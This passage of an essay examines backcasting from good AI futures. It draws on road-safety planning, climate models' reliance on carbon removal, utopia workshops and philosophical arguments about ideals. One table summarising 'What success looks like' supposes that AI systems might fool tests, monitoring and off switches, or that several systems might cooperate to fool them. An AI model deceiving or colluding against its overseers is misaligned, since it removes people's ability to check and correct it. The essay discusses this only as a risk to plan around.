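No single planner controls American roads, just as none controls AI. Road safety depends on states, car makers and 215 million drivers, and a coalition can only try to persuade them. Its planners still have two advantages over anyone backcasting from a good AI future. First, they agree on what to count, and an agency counts it every quarter. Second, cars stay on the road for many years, so a new technology spreads slowly enough for planners to respond, whereas an AI company can give a new model to all its users in a day.

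The Dutch results are less encouraging because they took so long. If an AI workshop in 2026 led to a network that developed as slowly, its first products and local plans would appear between 2031 and 2036, by which time the technology they were meant to shape might be obsolete. The method is better suited to slower work, such as training inspectors, reforming a benefits system or building a public computing centre. For anything urgent, the organisers would do better to work with one body that already has the power to act and ask it for a decision that year.

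The Dutch record is most relevant to research funders. A philanthropy such as Schmidt Sciences can keep funding promising work after a workshop ends, as the Dutch government did. Quist advises governments to continue their support for more than ten years. AI companies have their own money and their own reasons to compete. The food companies invested in the Dutch vision when it gave them something to sell, but an AI pathway that requires leading companies to release products later or earn less lacks that incentive. It is more likely to meet resistance like that of the Dutch agriculture ministry.

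A good outcome could also happen for reasons unrelated to anyone's backcast. If automated cars spread much sooner than the coalition expected in 2018, road deaths could fall sharply, and the Road to Zero would look like a success even if car makers had never read it. Similarly, if the leading AI companies agree on shared safety tests in 2029, a workshop in 2026 might have helped, but so might a new law, a serious accident or pressure from large customers.

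Organisers could collect better evidence cheaply. Before a workshop, participants would list what their organisations already plan to do over the next two years. Two years later, somebody outside the project would compare the lists with what the organisations did. If a ministry passed a law on AI testing and built a laboratory to do the tests, but had already planned the law, only the laboratory could be a result of the workshop. If too many organisations apply, the organisers could choose among them by lot and collect the same lists from those not chosen. If those organisations also build laboratories, the workshop probably wasn't the reason.

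## When does the imagined path assume away the hard part?

RAND's road-safety pathway needed state legislators to pass unpopular speed laws and gave them only a weak reason to do it, but legislators can at least pass such laws. The fault is more serious when a pathway depends on something nobody yet knows how to do, and its writers hardly notice because the ending they assumed requires it.

### A step the size of the gap

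People who backcast have a fixed ending and a list of steps they understand. If those steps fall short, a forecaster would lower the odds of the ending. A group that has agreed the ending happened can't do that, so its members tend to add whatever makes up the difference:

size of the assumed step = what the ending requires − what the known steps deliver

The imagined path assumes away the hard part when we include a step because the good outcome requires it, without considering whether the step is possible. For example, the story may have a treaty that is as strong as it needs to be and a breakthrough that comes in time.

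Working out the difference is reasonable if the writer checks the result against evidence from outside the backcast. Lovins, for example, could compare the efficiency gain that the soft path needed with a review by other people. A writer who skips that comparison and puts the step into the past tense along with everything else assumes away the hard part.

A facilitator writing for the Association of Professional Futurists has run backcasts at conferences and calls them "usually a recipe for chaos". One mistake the facilitator lists is describing the end state as if it had always existed, which leaves no change to explain.

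### A day in the life of Kai

*On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026) describes a workshop at SCRIPTS, a research centre in Berlin, on what AI might bring over the next ten years. One group of five wrote a dystopia, another a utopia and a third something ambivalent. Isabella Hermann, who took part as a science fiction expert, guided the utopian group despite her doubts about utopias.

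In her earlier workshops, hopeful visions were often clichés, with flying cars and household robots, or depended on unrealistic ideas about human nature. Her example is the belief that people with enough information will automatically make the right decisions. That belief is convenient for a story about AI because it treats a conflict of interests as a lack of information, and AI can supply information.

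In one hour, her 2026 group described the future it wanted and then sketched a day in the life of Kai, a teenager whose world has AI mostly in the background. The group avoided flying cars and wanted fair and efficient healthcare, teachers with more room for discussion, assistants that help people deal with public offices, open-source software, and a ban on business models whose algorithms encourage social division.

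The hard part is passing the ban, because companies that earn money from divisive algorithms would fight it. In Hermann's account, the ban is one of the things the group wished for, and nobody explains who passed it or how they won. One participant, who said he had never thought so positively about the future, concluded that people can realise anything they can imagine. But people can also imagine impossible things, such as perpetual motion. Hermann values the vision because it can guide and encourage people, which is a fair use of an hour's work, but the group's enthusiasm is not evidence that Kai's world is achievable.

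### How carbon removal entered the climate pathways

Climate researchers have met the same problem in quantitative work on a far larger scale. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to hold global warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Researchers convert a limit like this into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide that people can still emit. They use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy, land and climate, to compute low-cost ways of staying within the budget. The calculation resembles a backcast because it starts with the temperature limit and finds a path that meets it.

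Anderson and Peters (2016) examined 76 scenarios likely to keep warming below 2°C. The remaining carbon dioxide budget in these scenarios, counted from 2016, was between 600 and 1,200 billion tonnes, which would last 15 to 30 years at the emissions rate then of about 40 billion tonnes a year. Most of the scenarios stayed within the budget by relying on "negative emissions", which meant removing carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. In many, the amount removed was comparable to the entire remaining budget.

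The main method was bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, or BECCS. Farmers and foresters grow plants, which absorb carbon dioxide. Power stations burn the plants, capture the gas and store it underground. Carbon Brief's *Timeline* traces the idea to Kenneth Möllersten, a Swedish doctoral student who was looking for ways for paper mills to earn carbon credits. He presented it in Cambridge in 2001 to an audience that included Michael Obersteiner, a researcher at an Austrian institute. Obersteiner was annoyed that the accepted climate target was no stricter than the models of the time could reach, and BECCS offered a way to reach a lower one. They and several colleagues published a short paper in *Science* that year.

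Obersteiner and his colleagues had proposed bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) as a backstop. Governments would plan to meet an ambitious target without it, but prepare it in case the climate reacted worse than expected. Around 2005, modelling teams began to include BECCS in their ordinary pathways. At an expert meeting in 2007, researchers chose the lower of two very low-emissions scenarios for further study, and that scenario included BECCS. Other teams then set out to reproduce it. Obersteiner says the idea was "unfortunately misused".

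Chatham House, a London research institute, reports that negative emissions featured in 101 of the 116 scenarios consistent with 2°C in the fifth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and in 81 of 90 scenarios in the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C. *Negative emissions and international climate goals* (Hilaire, Minx and colleagues, 2019) finds that, unless modellers imposed drastic early cuts, radical changes in how people live or limits on technology, 85 per cent of the 2°C scenarios relied on removing more than 300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. The equivalent figure for 1.5°C was nearly 500 billion. Anderson and Peters say that growing the bioenergy crops would typically take one to two times the area of India, and when they wrote, the world had one large facility demonstrating carbon capture from bioenergy.

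This can happen even when modellers are careful, because the software searches for the cheapest path, usually assuming perfect knowledge of future technology, and gives future costs less weight. Suppose removing a tonne will cost $200 in fifty years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that counts as about $17 today (200 ÷ 1.05^50). If the removal is certain to work, any emissions cut now that costs more than $17 a tonne looks like a waste of money.

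### A gamble or a life-preserver?

Anderson and Peters called this reliance "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". They argued that if governments wait for removal and it fails, temperatures will rise rapidly towards the 4°C path that people feared before Paris, and poor communities that emitted little will suffer most. If governments instead cut emissions fast and removal also works, they can aim for a lower temperature. Anderson and Peters still wanted research on removal, and perhaps its use, but they wanted governments to plan cuts as though it would never work at scale.

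Lackner and other advocates of removal replied in a letter to *Science*, which Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to: The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016) reprints. They saw no evidence that faith in removal had delayed anything. They argued that countries fail to cut emissions because each hopes to benefit from the efforts of others, and that giving up on removal wouldn't change that. They compared removal to throwing a life-preserver to a drowning person, which may not work but is better than doing nothing. Anderson and Peters answered that governments were letting someone jump into a torrent on the promise of a rescue technology that nobody had developed. They also noted that scenarios without negative emissions use considerably less fossil fuel. This is good evidence of how much removal reduces the need to cut fossil fuel use in models, but it doesn't show that any real government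 did less because of it.

The modellers' own answer is more useful for backcasting. Hilaire and colleagues, some of whom had produced such scenarios, reviewed 138 studies. They found various pathways to 2°C that made no explicit use of carbon removal, though with steeper near-term cuts, but found none to 1.5°C. So in these models removal is one option among several for 2°C but necessary for 1.5°C. A reader who saw only one pathway to each limit could not have known this. Detlef van Vuuren, whose team did much to bring BECCS into the models, told Carbon Brief that decision-makers had to either follow the pathways and risk the technology never emerging, or make even stronger cuts early to keep their options open.

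The latest count, from *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026), supports the critics on BECCS. People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but 99.9 per cent of that comes from established methods, mostly planting forests. BECCS removed about half a million tonnes in 2025, roughly the same as in 2017. Spread evenly from 2030 to 2100, the 300 billion tonnes in the 2°C scenarios would come to more than 4 billion a year, about 8,000 times what BECCS removed in 2025.

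Newer methods of removing carbon dioxide are growing by 40 per cent a year, mainly thanks to biochar, a charcoal that holds carbon in the soil. They removed 2 million tonnes in 2025. At that rate they would remove about 11 million in 2030, but in the most ambitious 1.5°C scenarios they remove 70 million that year, which would require them to double every year. Companies have built only a fifth of the capacity they planned in recent years, and Microsoft alone accounts for 82 per cent of purchases. For all methods together, the same scenarios require 8.75 billion tonnes a year in 2050, while countries have pledged 3.6 billion. In Terra Daily's *Carbon dioxide removal slow to take off, alarming scientists*, the economist Massimo Tavoni says that interest is "much less than just two or three years ago".

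Still, anyone can make this comparison, because the pathways include a figure for removal. It took critics some effort to find it, since modellers usually reported net emissions, which don't show how much carbon dioxide people emit and then remove.

### What plays this part in stories about AI?

"Alignment was solved" is the assumption most likely to skip the hard part. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and a writer who assumes it succeeds can move on to medicine and leisure. "States cooperated" is another such assumption, as with the Delhi Accords in the 2022 contest. These events play the same role as BECCS in the climate models. They are large, come after the difficult years, and are as effective as the rest of the story requires.

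Progress on steps such as alignment and cooperation on AI has no unit, unlike BECCS, where an analyst can compare half a million tonnes with 4 billion. Nobody can say that researchers have solved a certain percentage of alignment. A group therefore has to look for the smallest working version of the step that exists today and ask what has kept it small. For cooperation on AI, that might be two governments that already share safety test results, and the group would ask which results they withhold.

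The assumption is harder to spot when AI itself does the difficult work in the story. People in 2035 ask a more capable system to solve alignment, and it does. As in the climate models, a future technology takes over a task that is difficult today. The story may turn out to be right, but anyone who tells it has to explain why people could trust the system that produced the solution.

A better way to handle such steps is to state them as conditions. Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues (2022), in *What success looks like*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sketch six routes through the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change society fundamentally. They say what each route depends on and why they doubt it:

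| Route | What has to be true | The writers' doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | A simple mechanism works most of the time, and people can understand and fix the exceptions | They would like it to be true but think it unlikely, and one exception could be disastrous |
| Many safeguards together | Tests, monitoring, off switches and laws improve faster than any AI system's ability to fool them | Several systems might cooperate to fool them, or someone might misuse AI deliberately |
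| Accident, then regulation | An AI trading system causes a crash that costs hundreds of millions of jobs, and governments respond with strict rules | AI is so useful, and so broad, that joint regulation is hard to achieve |
| Luck | The first transformative AI happens to be aligned, and its operators use it to align later systems | It takes luck and also a way to stop everyone else from using unaligned systems |
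| The United States and China cooperate | Great powers restrict development and accept inspections until joint research succeeds | Every relevant power has to be very willing, and able to restrain the others |
| An "Apollo Project" | One state gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety, and others give up their own programmes | A big lead is hard to get and hard to measure, and the leader may use it badly |

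Readers found further conditions the post had left out. One pointed out that the "easy" route leaves open whose goals the AI follows, and what happens if its builders mean well but have no idea what to do with it. The writers agreed and said they had left this out to save space. Another reader doubted that an accident would slow AI down. Governments might blame the country responsible and patch that one weakness, this reader argued, and a crash caused by a trading system would give them no reason to restrict ever-larger language models. A third asked how stable any of these successes would be. One of the writers replied that no realistic scenario seemed more stable than the world's present situation with nuclear weapons.

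These exchanges took place because the post's assumptions are easy to see. A reader who enjoys a story about Kai has much less to object to.

### Ten conditions and three routes

Hobbhahn and colleagues don't give probabilities, but a made-up example shows how much it helps to have several routes. A route needs ten conditions, and each has an 80 per cent chance. If they are independent, meaning that whether one holds makes no difference to the others, the chance that all ten hold is:

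0.8^10 ≈ 0.107, or about 11 per cent

A group can find every step in its story quite likely and still have written something that will probably never happen. Three independent routes of this kind do better. Each fails with a probability of 0.893, so the chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.893^3 ≈ 0.29, or about 29 per cent

In practice the conditions are linked. Suppose relations between governments are equally likely to be good or bad, and each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding when they are good and 65 per cent when they are bad. The average is still 80 per cent, but the chance that all ten hold is now (0.95^10 + 0.65^10) / 2, or about 31 per cent, nearly three times the earlier 11 per cent. Conditions with a common cause tend to hold or fail together, which makes a story that needs all of them more likely. Conditions can also conflict, for example if a treaty requires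 openness about AI while security requires secrecy, and the chance can then fall below 11 per cent.

A common cause has the opposite effect on a set of routes, lowering the chance that at least one works. If three routes are independent and each has a 31 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is 67 per cent. If all three depend on the same relations between governments, it is only about 49 per cent, because when those relations are bad the routes nearly always fail together. Estimating each step given the earlier ones accounts for dependence within a route, but not between routes.

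Giving every condition an 80 per cent chance also overstates the odds of a story with one very hard step. If a route has ten independent conditions, nine with an 80 per cent chance and one with a 10 per cent chance, it works about 1.3 per cent of the time. Adding routes soon stops helping if they all need the same doubtful condition. For example, if every route requires alignment, and alignment has a 20 per cent chance, no number of routes can raise the total above 20 per cent. Most of Hobbhahn and colleagues' routes do need somebody to align powerful AI eventually, and differ more in how people get the time to do it.

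### Starting from what the present allows

Dave Snowden's objection would apply even if every step in a pathway were possible. Snowden founded the Cynefin Company, a consultancy that applies the science of complex systems to organisations. In *Start a journey with a sense of direction*, he calls trying to "design an idealised future state" the most fundamental error of three decades. He argues that people will never agree on one, and that circumstances change while they work towards it. He recommends looking at what the present could turn into with a small push, which he calls the "adjacent possible", and setting more specific goals as the situation becomes clearer.

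Someone who backcasts reasons that if each event causes the next, people can reach the last by arranging the first. Cognitive Edge (2012), an earlier name for Snowden's firm, objects that forecasting and backcasting are both linear and differ only in direction. On this view, a complex system tends to develop in some ways and resists others, but the same action won't produce the same result twice except by accident. Cognitive Edge therefore wants planners to test how the system responds before they choose a direction. They may still decide to go against its tendencies, but they will know the drawbacks. In *Casting around*, Snowden adds that people who work like this may end up somewhere they hadn't planned to go and prefer it.

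For example, two rival AI companies could exchange safety test results for six months. If the exchange goes well, more companies join. If the lawyers stop it in week three, everyone has learned something about the obstacles to a treaty, and little has been lost.

Snowden makes exceptions for engineering challenges such as the moon landing, where the science is already known. In a 2012 post on backcasting, Snowden makes a similar concession for energy policy, because engineers can determine objectively whether the steps are feasible. The history of bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) suggests some caution even there, since many energy modellers had ample engineering knowledge and still built their pathways around this unproven technology.

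Lovins's complaint about planning "one power station at a time" is a good reply to Snowden, because a series of sensible next steps can commit a country to a path it wouldn't have chosen. The invented health board also wouldn't have begun by training eye specialists if it had looked only for the nearest useful step. Whether a group needs an end state depends largely on how long its first actions take to have an effect and how easily it can reverse them. An exchange of test results can start without an end state, but a government that has to train inspectors for ten years needs some idea of what they will inspect.

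Snowden accepts a "general sense" of where people would like to be, and The Cynefin Co's *Everything that we see is a shadow* (2012) calls the approaches complementary. Van der Voorn, Quist and Loorbach (2026) reach a similar position in *Advancing backcasting for transformative water management*, starting from backcasting. They want backcasts to guide small, gradual steps, and they expect planners to switch pathways as conditions change.

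### Keeping the hard part in the story

Groups can write several visions, as long as at least one omits the doubtful step. The 2°C pathways without carbon removal are valuable because they show what meeting the target would cost without it. The equivalent for AI is a good 2050 in which nobody solved alignment and people limited the systems they built. Some groups will find that world less attractive and others won't be able to make it believable, but both will learn how much of their first vision depended on a single event.

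They can also check the path by reading it forwards. Hines, Schutte and Romero did this in *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting* for the US Forest Service, which had scenarios for North American forests in 2090 and wanted something closer to the present. For three of those scenarios, a collapse and two kinds of transformation, the team worked back from 2090 to 2060 and then to 2035 on twelve topics, such as technology, wildfire and the economy. It then read each sequence forwards, asked whether it seemed plausible, and made adjustments.

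A forward check catches only the errors that the people doing it know enough to notice. In the finished forest scenarios, warming reaches 2.5°C by 2035 in one story and 1.2°C in another. Temperature responds slowly to changes in emissions, so the two figures should be close that early, and a climate scientist would probably have asked for both stories to be revised. Hines and colleagues say it isn't yet clear how useful their scenarios will be.

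Here is how the check might work on an invented vision in which, by 2045, international inspectors test every very powerful AI system before its release:

| Year | The step, found by working backwards | The question, on the way forwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Leading companies let a national laboratory test their systems | What do they gain? Perhaps customers who insist on it |
| 2033 | The United States and China each make such tests compulsory | Why would they? Companies that already comply want their rivals to face the same rules |
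| 2039 | Each country admits the other's inspectors | Why would they? Testing at home gives neither government a reason to let a rival in |
| 2045 | Inspectors cover every such system | How do they find one that nobody has declared? |

When the group works backwards, it seems natural for countries to let inspectors in by 2039, because inspectors can't cover everything in 2045 without that access. But nothing earlier in the path explains why countries would agree. The group has assumed this step and should mark it as unexplained instead of inventing a summit where everyone cooperates.

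A premortem is then most useful when applied to that step rather than the whole vision. Participants suppose that the exchange of inspectors collapsed in 2039 and each give two or three reasons. One may write that the inspectors would have seen military secrets, and another that one side trained its best system in a hidden data centre. Work on both problems could begin now, with research into ways to test a system without revealing how it works and ways to detect large computing centres.

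Some of that work is worth doing even if the inspectors never arrive. Hobbhahn and colleagues list actions that would make each of their six routes more likely. Only red teams, people who deliberately look for ways to make a system fail, appear under three of them. They would help with the safeguards, with regulation after an accident and with the Apollo Project. But red teams won't persuade two governments to trust each other, so, like the no-regrets actions in the Washington workshop, they may be too modest for the hardest future.

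Obersteiner's original plan for BECCS, which was to develop it without relying on it, is a good model for the step that remains doubtful. The group with the inspectors could fund research on confidential testing and set 2033 as the date for judging it. If nobody has shown by then that inspectors can test a system without learning its secrets, the group would drop the exchange from its pathway and work out how good a 2045 is possible when each country tests only its own systems.

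## Who decides what counts as a good future?

Explaining "what went right" involves judging events, and two people can agree on what happened but disagree about whether it was good. Suppose international inspectors test every very powerful AI system by 2045. Someone who fears a catastrophe would call that a success, while someone who fears a world government might count it as something that went wrong. Few people object to reducing deaths from cancer or road accidents, but people can disagree about much more in a vision of a whole society.

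### A Hungarian view of 2060

In the summer of 2022, researchers in Hungary brought together people from business, universities and civil society whose work involved AI or technology more broadly. On the first of two separate days, participants moved between small groups and wrote headlines from an ideal future, on themes the researchers had chosen. The researchers combined these into a single text, which participants reviewed and helped revise. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas, then worked out the steps in 2050, 2040 and 2025 that would lead there.

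In the panel's 2060, people regard AI as part of their environment, like the natural world, and neither human activity nor AI burdens the planet more than it can bear. Profit motivates less of what people do. Society rewards useful activities that nobody pays for today, so people can be "human beings rather than human doings". AI is widely owned, and anyone can inspect AI systems and develop them further. People form small communities that govern themselves through liquid democracy and can decline to use AI.

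The researchers then mapped the causes and effects in participants' arguments. Ten factors led directly to individual well-being, which participants treated as the aim of the whole system. Other factors were preconditions, which affected other parts of the system but weren't affected by them. These included human oversight of AI, openness, participation and respect for the Earth's capacity to regenerate. The researchers compare these preconditions to credos and think that anyone who questioned them would probably end up with a different vision.

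An entrepreneur might agree that well-being is the aim but believe that companies improve AI mainly to make money. To that entrepreneur, a 2060 with much less profit-seeking might be one in which cures arrived decades late.

All the participants were white, and all but one were men. The researchers had tried to recruit a more diverse panel and thought the result reflected who develops AI in Hungary. They also note that participants hardly discussed human enhancement or virtual environments, and mentioned bias, inequality and cultural differences without going into detail. Nobody brought up China's social credit system or the European Union's regulations, though all the participants were European. The researchers attribute these gaps to a lack of time, but the choice of participants may also have mattered. Someone who had been denied a loan because of biased software would probably have given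 bias more attention.

The researchers recommend that policymakers use experts' visions like this one. People who work with AI know more than others about what it might be able to do, but that doesn't make them better judges of how much profit-seeking a society should have.

### Six positive futures

Visions built on rapid growth start from different values. Some came from a project that Stuart Russell, whose panel question led to AI2050, launched in April 2020 with the management consultant Charles-Edouard Bouée. The two worked through the World Economic Forum, which brings together business and political leaders, and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *The secret to designing a positive future with AI?* (Russell and Bouée, 2020) gives the starting hypothesis that AI systems will eventually be able to do most of what people now call work.

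Russell wanted to know what such a world would have to be like for people to want their children to live in it. Russell says in an interview on the World Economic Forum's site that science fiction offers some attractive models, but economists find that they "don't hang together" as economies, because people in them would have no incentive to keep doing what the story requires. The economists Russell had met at Davos suggested little beyond private unemployment insurance, so Russell put economists and novelists in the same workshops.

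The designers of the online workshop for about 90 people had to rethink their usual methods. According to Techdirt, they worried that deciding the ending in advance would leave no room for surprises and that a perfect world would be boring, so they built problems into the exercises. Each group chose the qualities its society should maximise and how to measure them, and another group then explained how pursuing those measures could go badly wrong. Later, the organisers announced that an earthquake had left millions of people hurt, missing or dead, and asked how each world's institutions had coped. Finally, participants played people living in these worlds and discussed whether they could find meaning there.

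More than 150 experts took part in the project's workshops and interviews. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) describes the resulting visions. The difficulties in the right-hand column come from Catenacci's *Positive AI Economic Futures* (2022), a summary of the Forum report with the same title.

| Vision | What is good about it | The main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
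| Shared economic prosperity | The world economy is ten times larger, and people everywhere share the gains | A few billionaires could end up owning all the important assets |
| Realigned companies | Large companies develop AI that benefits humanity, without holding too much power | Digital technology tends to concentrate wealth and power |
| Flexible labour markets | People find work in newly created professions | Those most likely to lose their jobs are often least able to take the new ones |
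| Human-centric AI | Society decides against excessive automation | The tax system favours automation |
| Fulfilling jobs | Machines do the unsafe and boring work | Employers could use AI to watch workers and set harsher targets |
| Civic empowerment and human flourishing | A basic income covers people's needs, and they find meaning in unpaid activities | Some people may find life without work meaningless |

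Participants fell into two camps over work. One camp hoped that people who no longer needed jobs would explore, improve themselves and volunteer, usually with the support of a universal basic income. The other thought such an income would be an admission of failure, because it is based on the assumption that most people have nothing of economic value to offer. This camp wanted people to earn a living from work that others prefer a human to do, such as therapy, tutoring and community-building. Both camps could accept the same forecast of AI and still disagree about whether a good life requires a job.

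Russell and Susskind conclude that there is no consensus on which future to aim for, and that none of the six is "unambiguously achievable or desirable". Russell still held this view in late 2025. In a podcast quoted in Prophecy Update's *AI pioneer says AI could replace almost every job* (2025), a blog's copy of a news report, he said that no AI researcher, economist, science fiction writer or futurist had yet convincingly described a world where machines do all the productive work.

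The first vision in the table also conflicts with the Hungarian one. If today's burden on the planet is the most it can bear, an economy ten times larger can do at most a tenth as much damage per unit of output. (For the twentyfold economy in RAND's Rising Choir, the limit is a twentieth.) Engineers might achieve that, but the Hungarian panel also wanted to end overconsumption, and greater efficiency would not satisfy people who think others already consume too much.

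### Asking more people

The obvious remedy for a panel with one woman is to invite a wider range of people. They are likely to notice what a narrow group misses, and people are more willing to accept a goal if they had a say in it. But they won't necessarily agree. The Forum's organisers consulted far more people than the Hungarian researchers did and ended up with six visions instead of one.

Discussion can also reopen a question that people thought they had settled. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes an exercise set in a 2030 where AI could take over everyone's job. Participants came with ideas for unemployment insurance, retraining and basic incomes, but by the end they were asking what people's participation in the economy is for.

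A vote may not help either. Suppose that three groups of equal size rank three of the Forum's visions:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Civic empowerment | Human-centric AI | Flexible labour markets |
| Factory workers | Human-centric AI | Flexible labour markets | Civic empowerment |
| Business owners | Flexible labour markets | Civic empowerment | Human-centric AI |

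Two out of three groups prefer civic empowerment to human-centric AI, two out of three prefer human-centric AI to flexible labour markets, and two out of three prefer flexible labour markets to civic empowerment. So whichever vision is chosen, a majority would have preferred another. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

An organiser who knows the rankings can decide the result by choosing the order of the votes. If the first vote is between civic empowerment and human-centric AI, civic empowerment wins and then loses to flexible labour markets. If the first vote is between human-centric AI and flexible labour markets, human-centric AI wins and then loses to civic empowerment.

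Some of the people with the most at stake can't attend because they haven't been born yet. The Hungarian panel imagined 2060, when everyone under 38 will have been born after the panel met.

### Steps that suit several visions

Groups can also keep their different visions and look for actions that would help with all of them. Partnership on AI's workshop used a similar test, but its two futures differed in how fast AI advanced, which people with the same goals can disagree about. Finding actions that suit people with different goals is harder.

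Russell and Susskind found some common ground between the two camps in the argument over work. Both need schools and researchers to change direction, either to prepare people for life without a job or to make them much better at helping one another. Russell points out that Americans pay a surgeon about $5,000 an hour to mend a broken leg and a babysitter about $5 an hour to look after their children. He thinks this is because the surgeon knows how to do the job and the babysitter doesn't really, since scientists have learned far more about bones than about raising children. Research on raising children would be useful whether it is applied by paid tutors or by parents with free time.

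The agreement may end once people work out the details. A school that prepares pupils for paid work in therapy would have to teach different things in the same hours from one that prepares them for a life of their own choosing. Where two visions conflict directly, a step that suits both tends to avoid the conflict. The Hungarian panel and someone who wants the economy to grow tenfold could both support publishing the energy use of every data centre, but they would still disagree about how many to build.

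### The case against a fixed ideal

Some philosophers think that planners shouldn't start from an ideal society. Karl Popper made the classic argument in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that no rational method can settle disagreements about the ideal, so people who insist on a complete blueprint will be tempted to use force against those who want a different one. Rebuilding a society also takes so long that people's ideals may change before the work is done. And when planners change everything at once, they can't tell which change caused which result, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

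Popper preferred "piecemeal engineering", in which reformers tackle the most urgent evils, change one institution at a time and correct what doesn't work. People who could never agree on a perfect society can often agree that children shouldn't go hungry. Popper didn't object to reformers having an ideal, as long as they didn't treat it as a plan.

Gerald Gaus discusses a weakness in this approach in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). A society that makes one small improvement after another may be like a hiker who always walks uphill and ends up on the nearest hill. To reach the mountain across the valley, the hiker has to go down first. An ideal is therefore useful only if people know where the mountain is. Gaus argues that they don't, because they understand societies similar to their own fairly well and very different ones badly. They have to choose between a nearby improvement they can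 be fairly sure of and a distant ideal they may have misjudged.

Some invented numbers show what the choice involves. A society scores 50 out of 100, and a modest reform would certainly raise it to 60. The ideal scores 100, but the way there leads down to 35, and if the attempt fails the society stays at 35. If the attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the average result is:

100p + 35(1 − p)

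This is more than 60 only if p is above about 38 per cent. The result therefore depends on p, the chance of reaching a society that nobody has seen, and backcasting is likely to inflate it, because people who explain a success come to think it more likely. The scores are just as doubtful. Gaus stresses that people with different values would score the same society differently. A future that the Hungarian panel rates highly could be one that the entrepreneur rates poorly. He therefore argues for rules that people with different ideals can all live with, even if few of them think the rules are perfect.

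People who defend stating aims reply that somebody will choose a direction anyway. MacAskill (2026) points out in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* that many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build AI far more capable than any human, yet almost nobody has described a good world to follow it. If the public and its governments won't say what they want, they leave the decision to whoever builds the technology. In a small example from Fathom's workshops, participants playing negotiators in talks between the United States and China found that they couldn't bargain with the other side until they had a shared vision for AI at home.

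This reply is strongest when change is fast, because Popper's method is weakest there. Piecemeal reform takes time, since people have to see what one change has done before they make the next. A few companies could transform the economy within several years, without anyone having drawn up a blueprint, while reformers might still be studying the first effects. But people can state an aim without describing an ideal society. Voters can demand that no company control the courts or the food supply without picturing 2060. They also need a way to make the companies comply, which a vision won't provide.

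### Keeping the options open

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes aiming for a good stopping place instead of a final destination. In an essay on Forethought's site, he accepts much of the case against utopias. Every generation has had people who felt sure they knew what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found the mistakes obvious. According to *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview summary, he also does not want to rely on fixing one problem at a time, because that could miss a threat to humanity's survival.

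In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) calls the stopping place "viatopia", a state in which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those turn out to be. It would probably have a very low risk of extinction or similar disasters, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions. MacAskill compares this to the US Constitutional Convention, which, on his account, established a way of making decisions and left room for experiment.

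He thinks surviving is only part of the problem. Suppose that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and that the future will then be only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. The gains, as shares of the best feasible future, are:

- from removing all risk of catastrophe: 0.2 × 10% = 2%
- from making the futures in which humanity survives as good as possible: 0.8 × 90% = 72%

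The second gain is 36 times the first. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, though he thinks progress on improving the future may be harder to make than progress on surviving.

The 10 per cent figure is a moral judgement, however. Someone who thinks a peaceful, prosperous version of today's world would be nearly as good as possible might put it at 90 per cent. Removing the risk of catastrophe would then be worth 18 per cent and improving the future only 8 per cent, so the priorities would be reversed. We can calculate what follows from a view about what is good, but the calculation can't establish which view is correct.

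Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests ways to keep options open. Governments could delay claims on resources in space, slow the fastest phase of AI development, and make new laws and institutions expire unless somebody renews them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founding countries signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

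Viatopia isn't neutral between visions, since a person who believes one religion should govern everybody won't want many moral views to flourish. The Hungarian panel might object that some options close while others stay open, since a forest that people clear while they deliberate may not grow back. The methods can also conflict. Letting one country get far ahead would give it time to slow down, but Forethought recognises that the lead could also make it powerful enough to become an autocracy and dominate everyone else.

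Still, a group could use viatopia as the vision for a backcast. The group would have to explain how, by 2050, no government, company or generation had been able to settle the future for everyone after it. Its timeline might include an AI treaty that countries agree to in 2034 and have to renew in 2054. The group should then consider which country will be strongest in 2054, because that country may have the least reason to renew.

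### Who pays, and what the premise leaves out

Somebody pays for the exercise and writes its opening question before anyone argues about the vision. CHAI's *Professor Stuart Russell and Caroline Jeanmaire Organize Virtual Workshop* (2020) names Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from AI, as the funder of the Forum workshops. Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund AI2050. Neither fact shows that a funder changed anyone's answer. To find out, researchers would have to run the same exercise under different sponsors and compare the results, which would not be expensive.

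The premises of these exercises exclude some futures. Participants in the Forum's workshops had to suppose that AI would become able to do most work. They could still choose not to use it that way, as the human-centric vision does, but the premise ruled out a good future in which nobody had built such systems. The Future of Life Institute's contest required a future with AGI, and anyone answering the AI2050 question has to suppose that AI turned out hugely beneficial. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, criticises technology leaders for spreading the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and that only they can keep humanity safe from it. People who spend a day assuming that powerful AI has arrived may find that idea more natural afterwards, even though the organisers may have adopted the premise only to save time.

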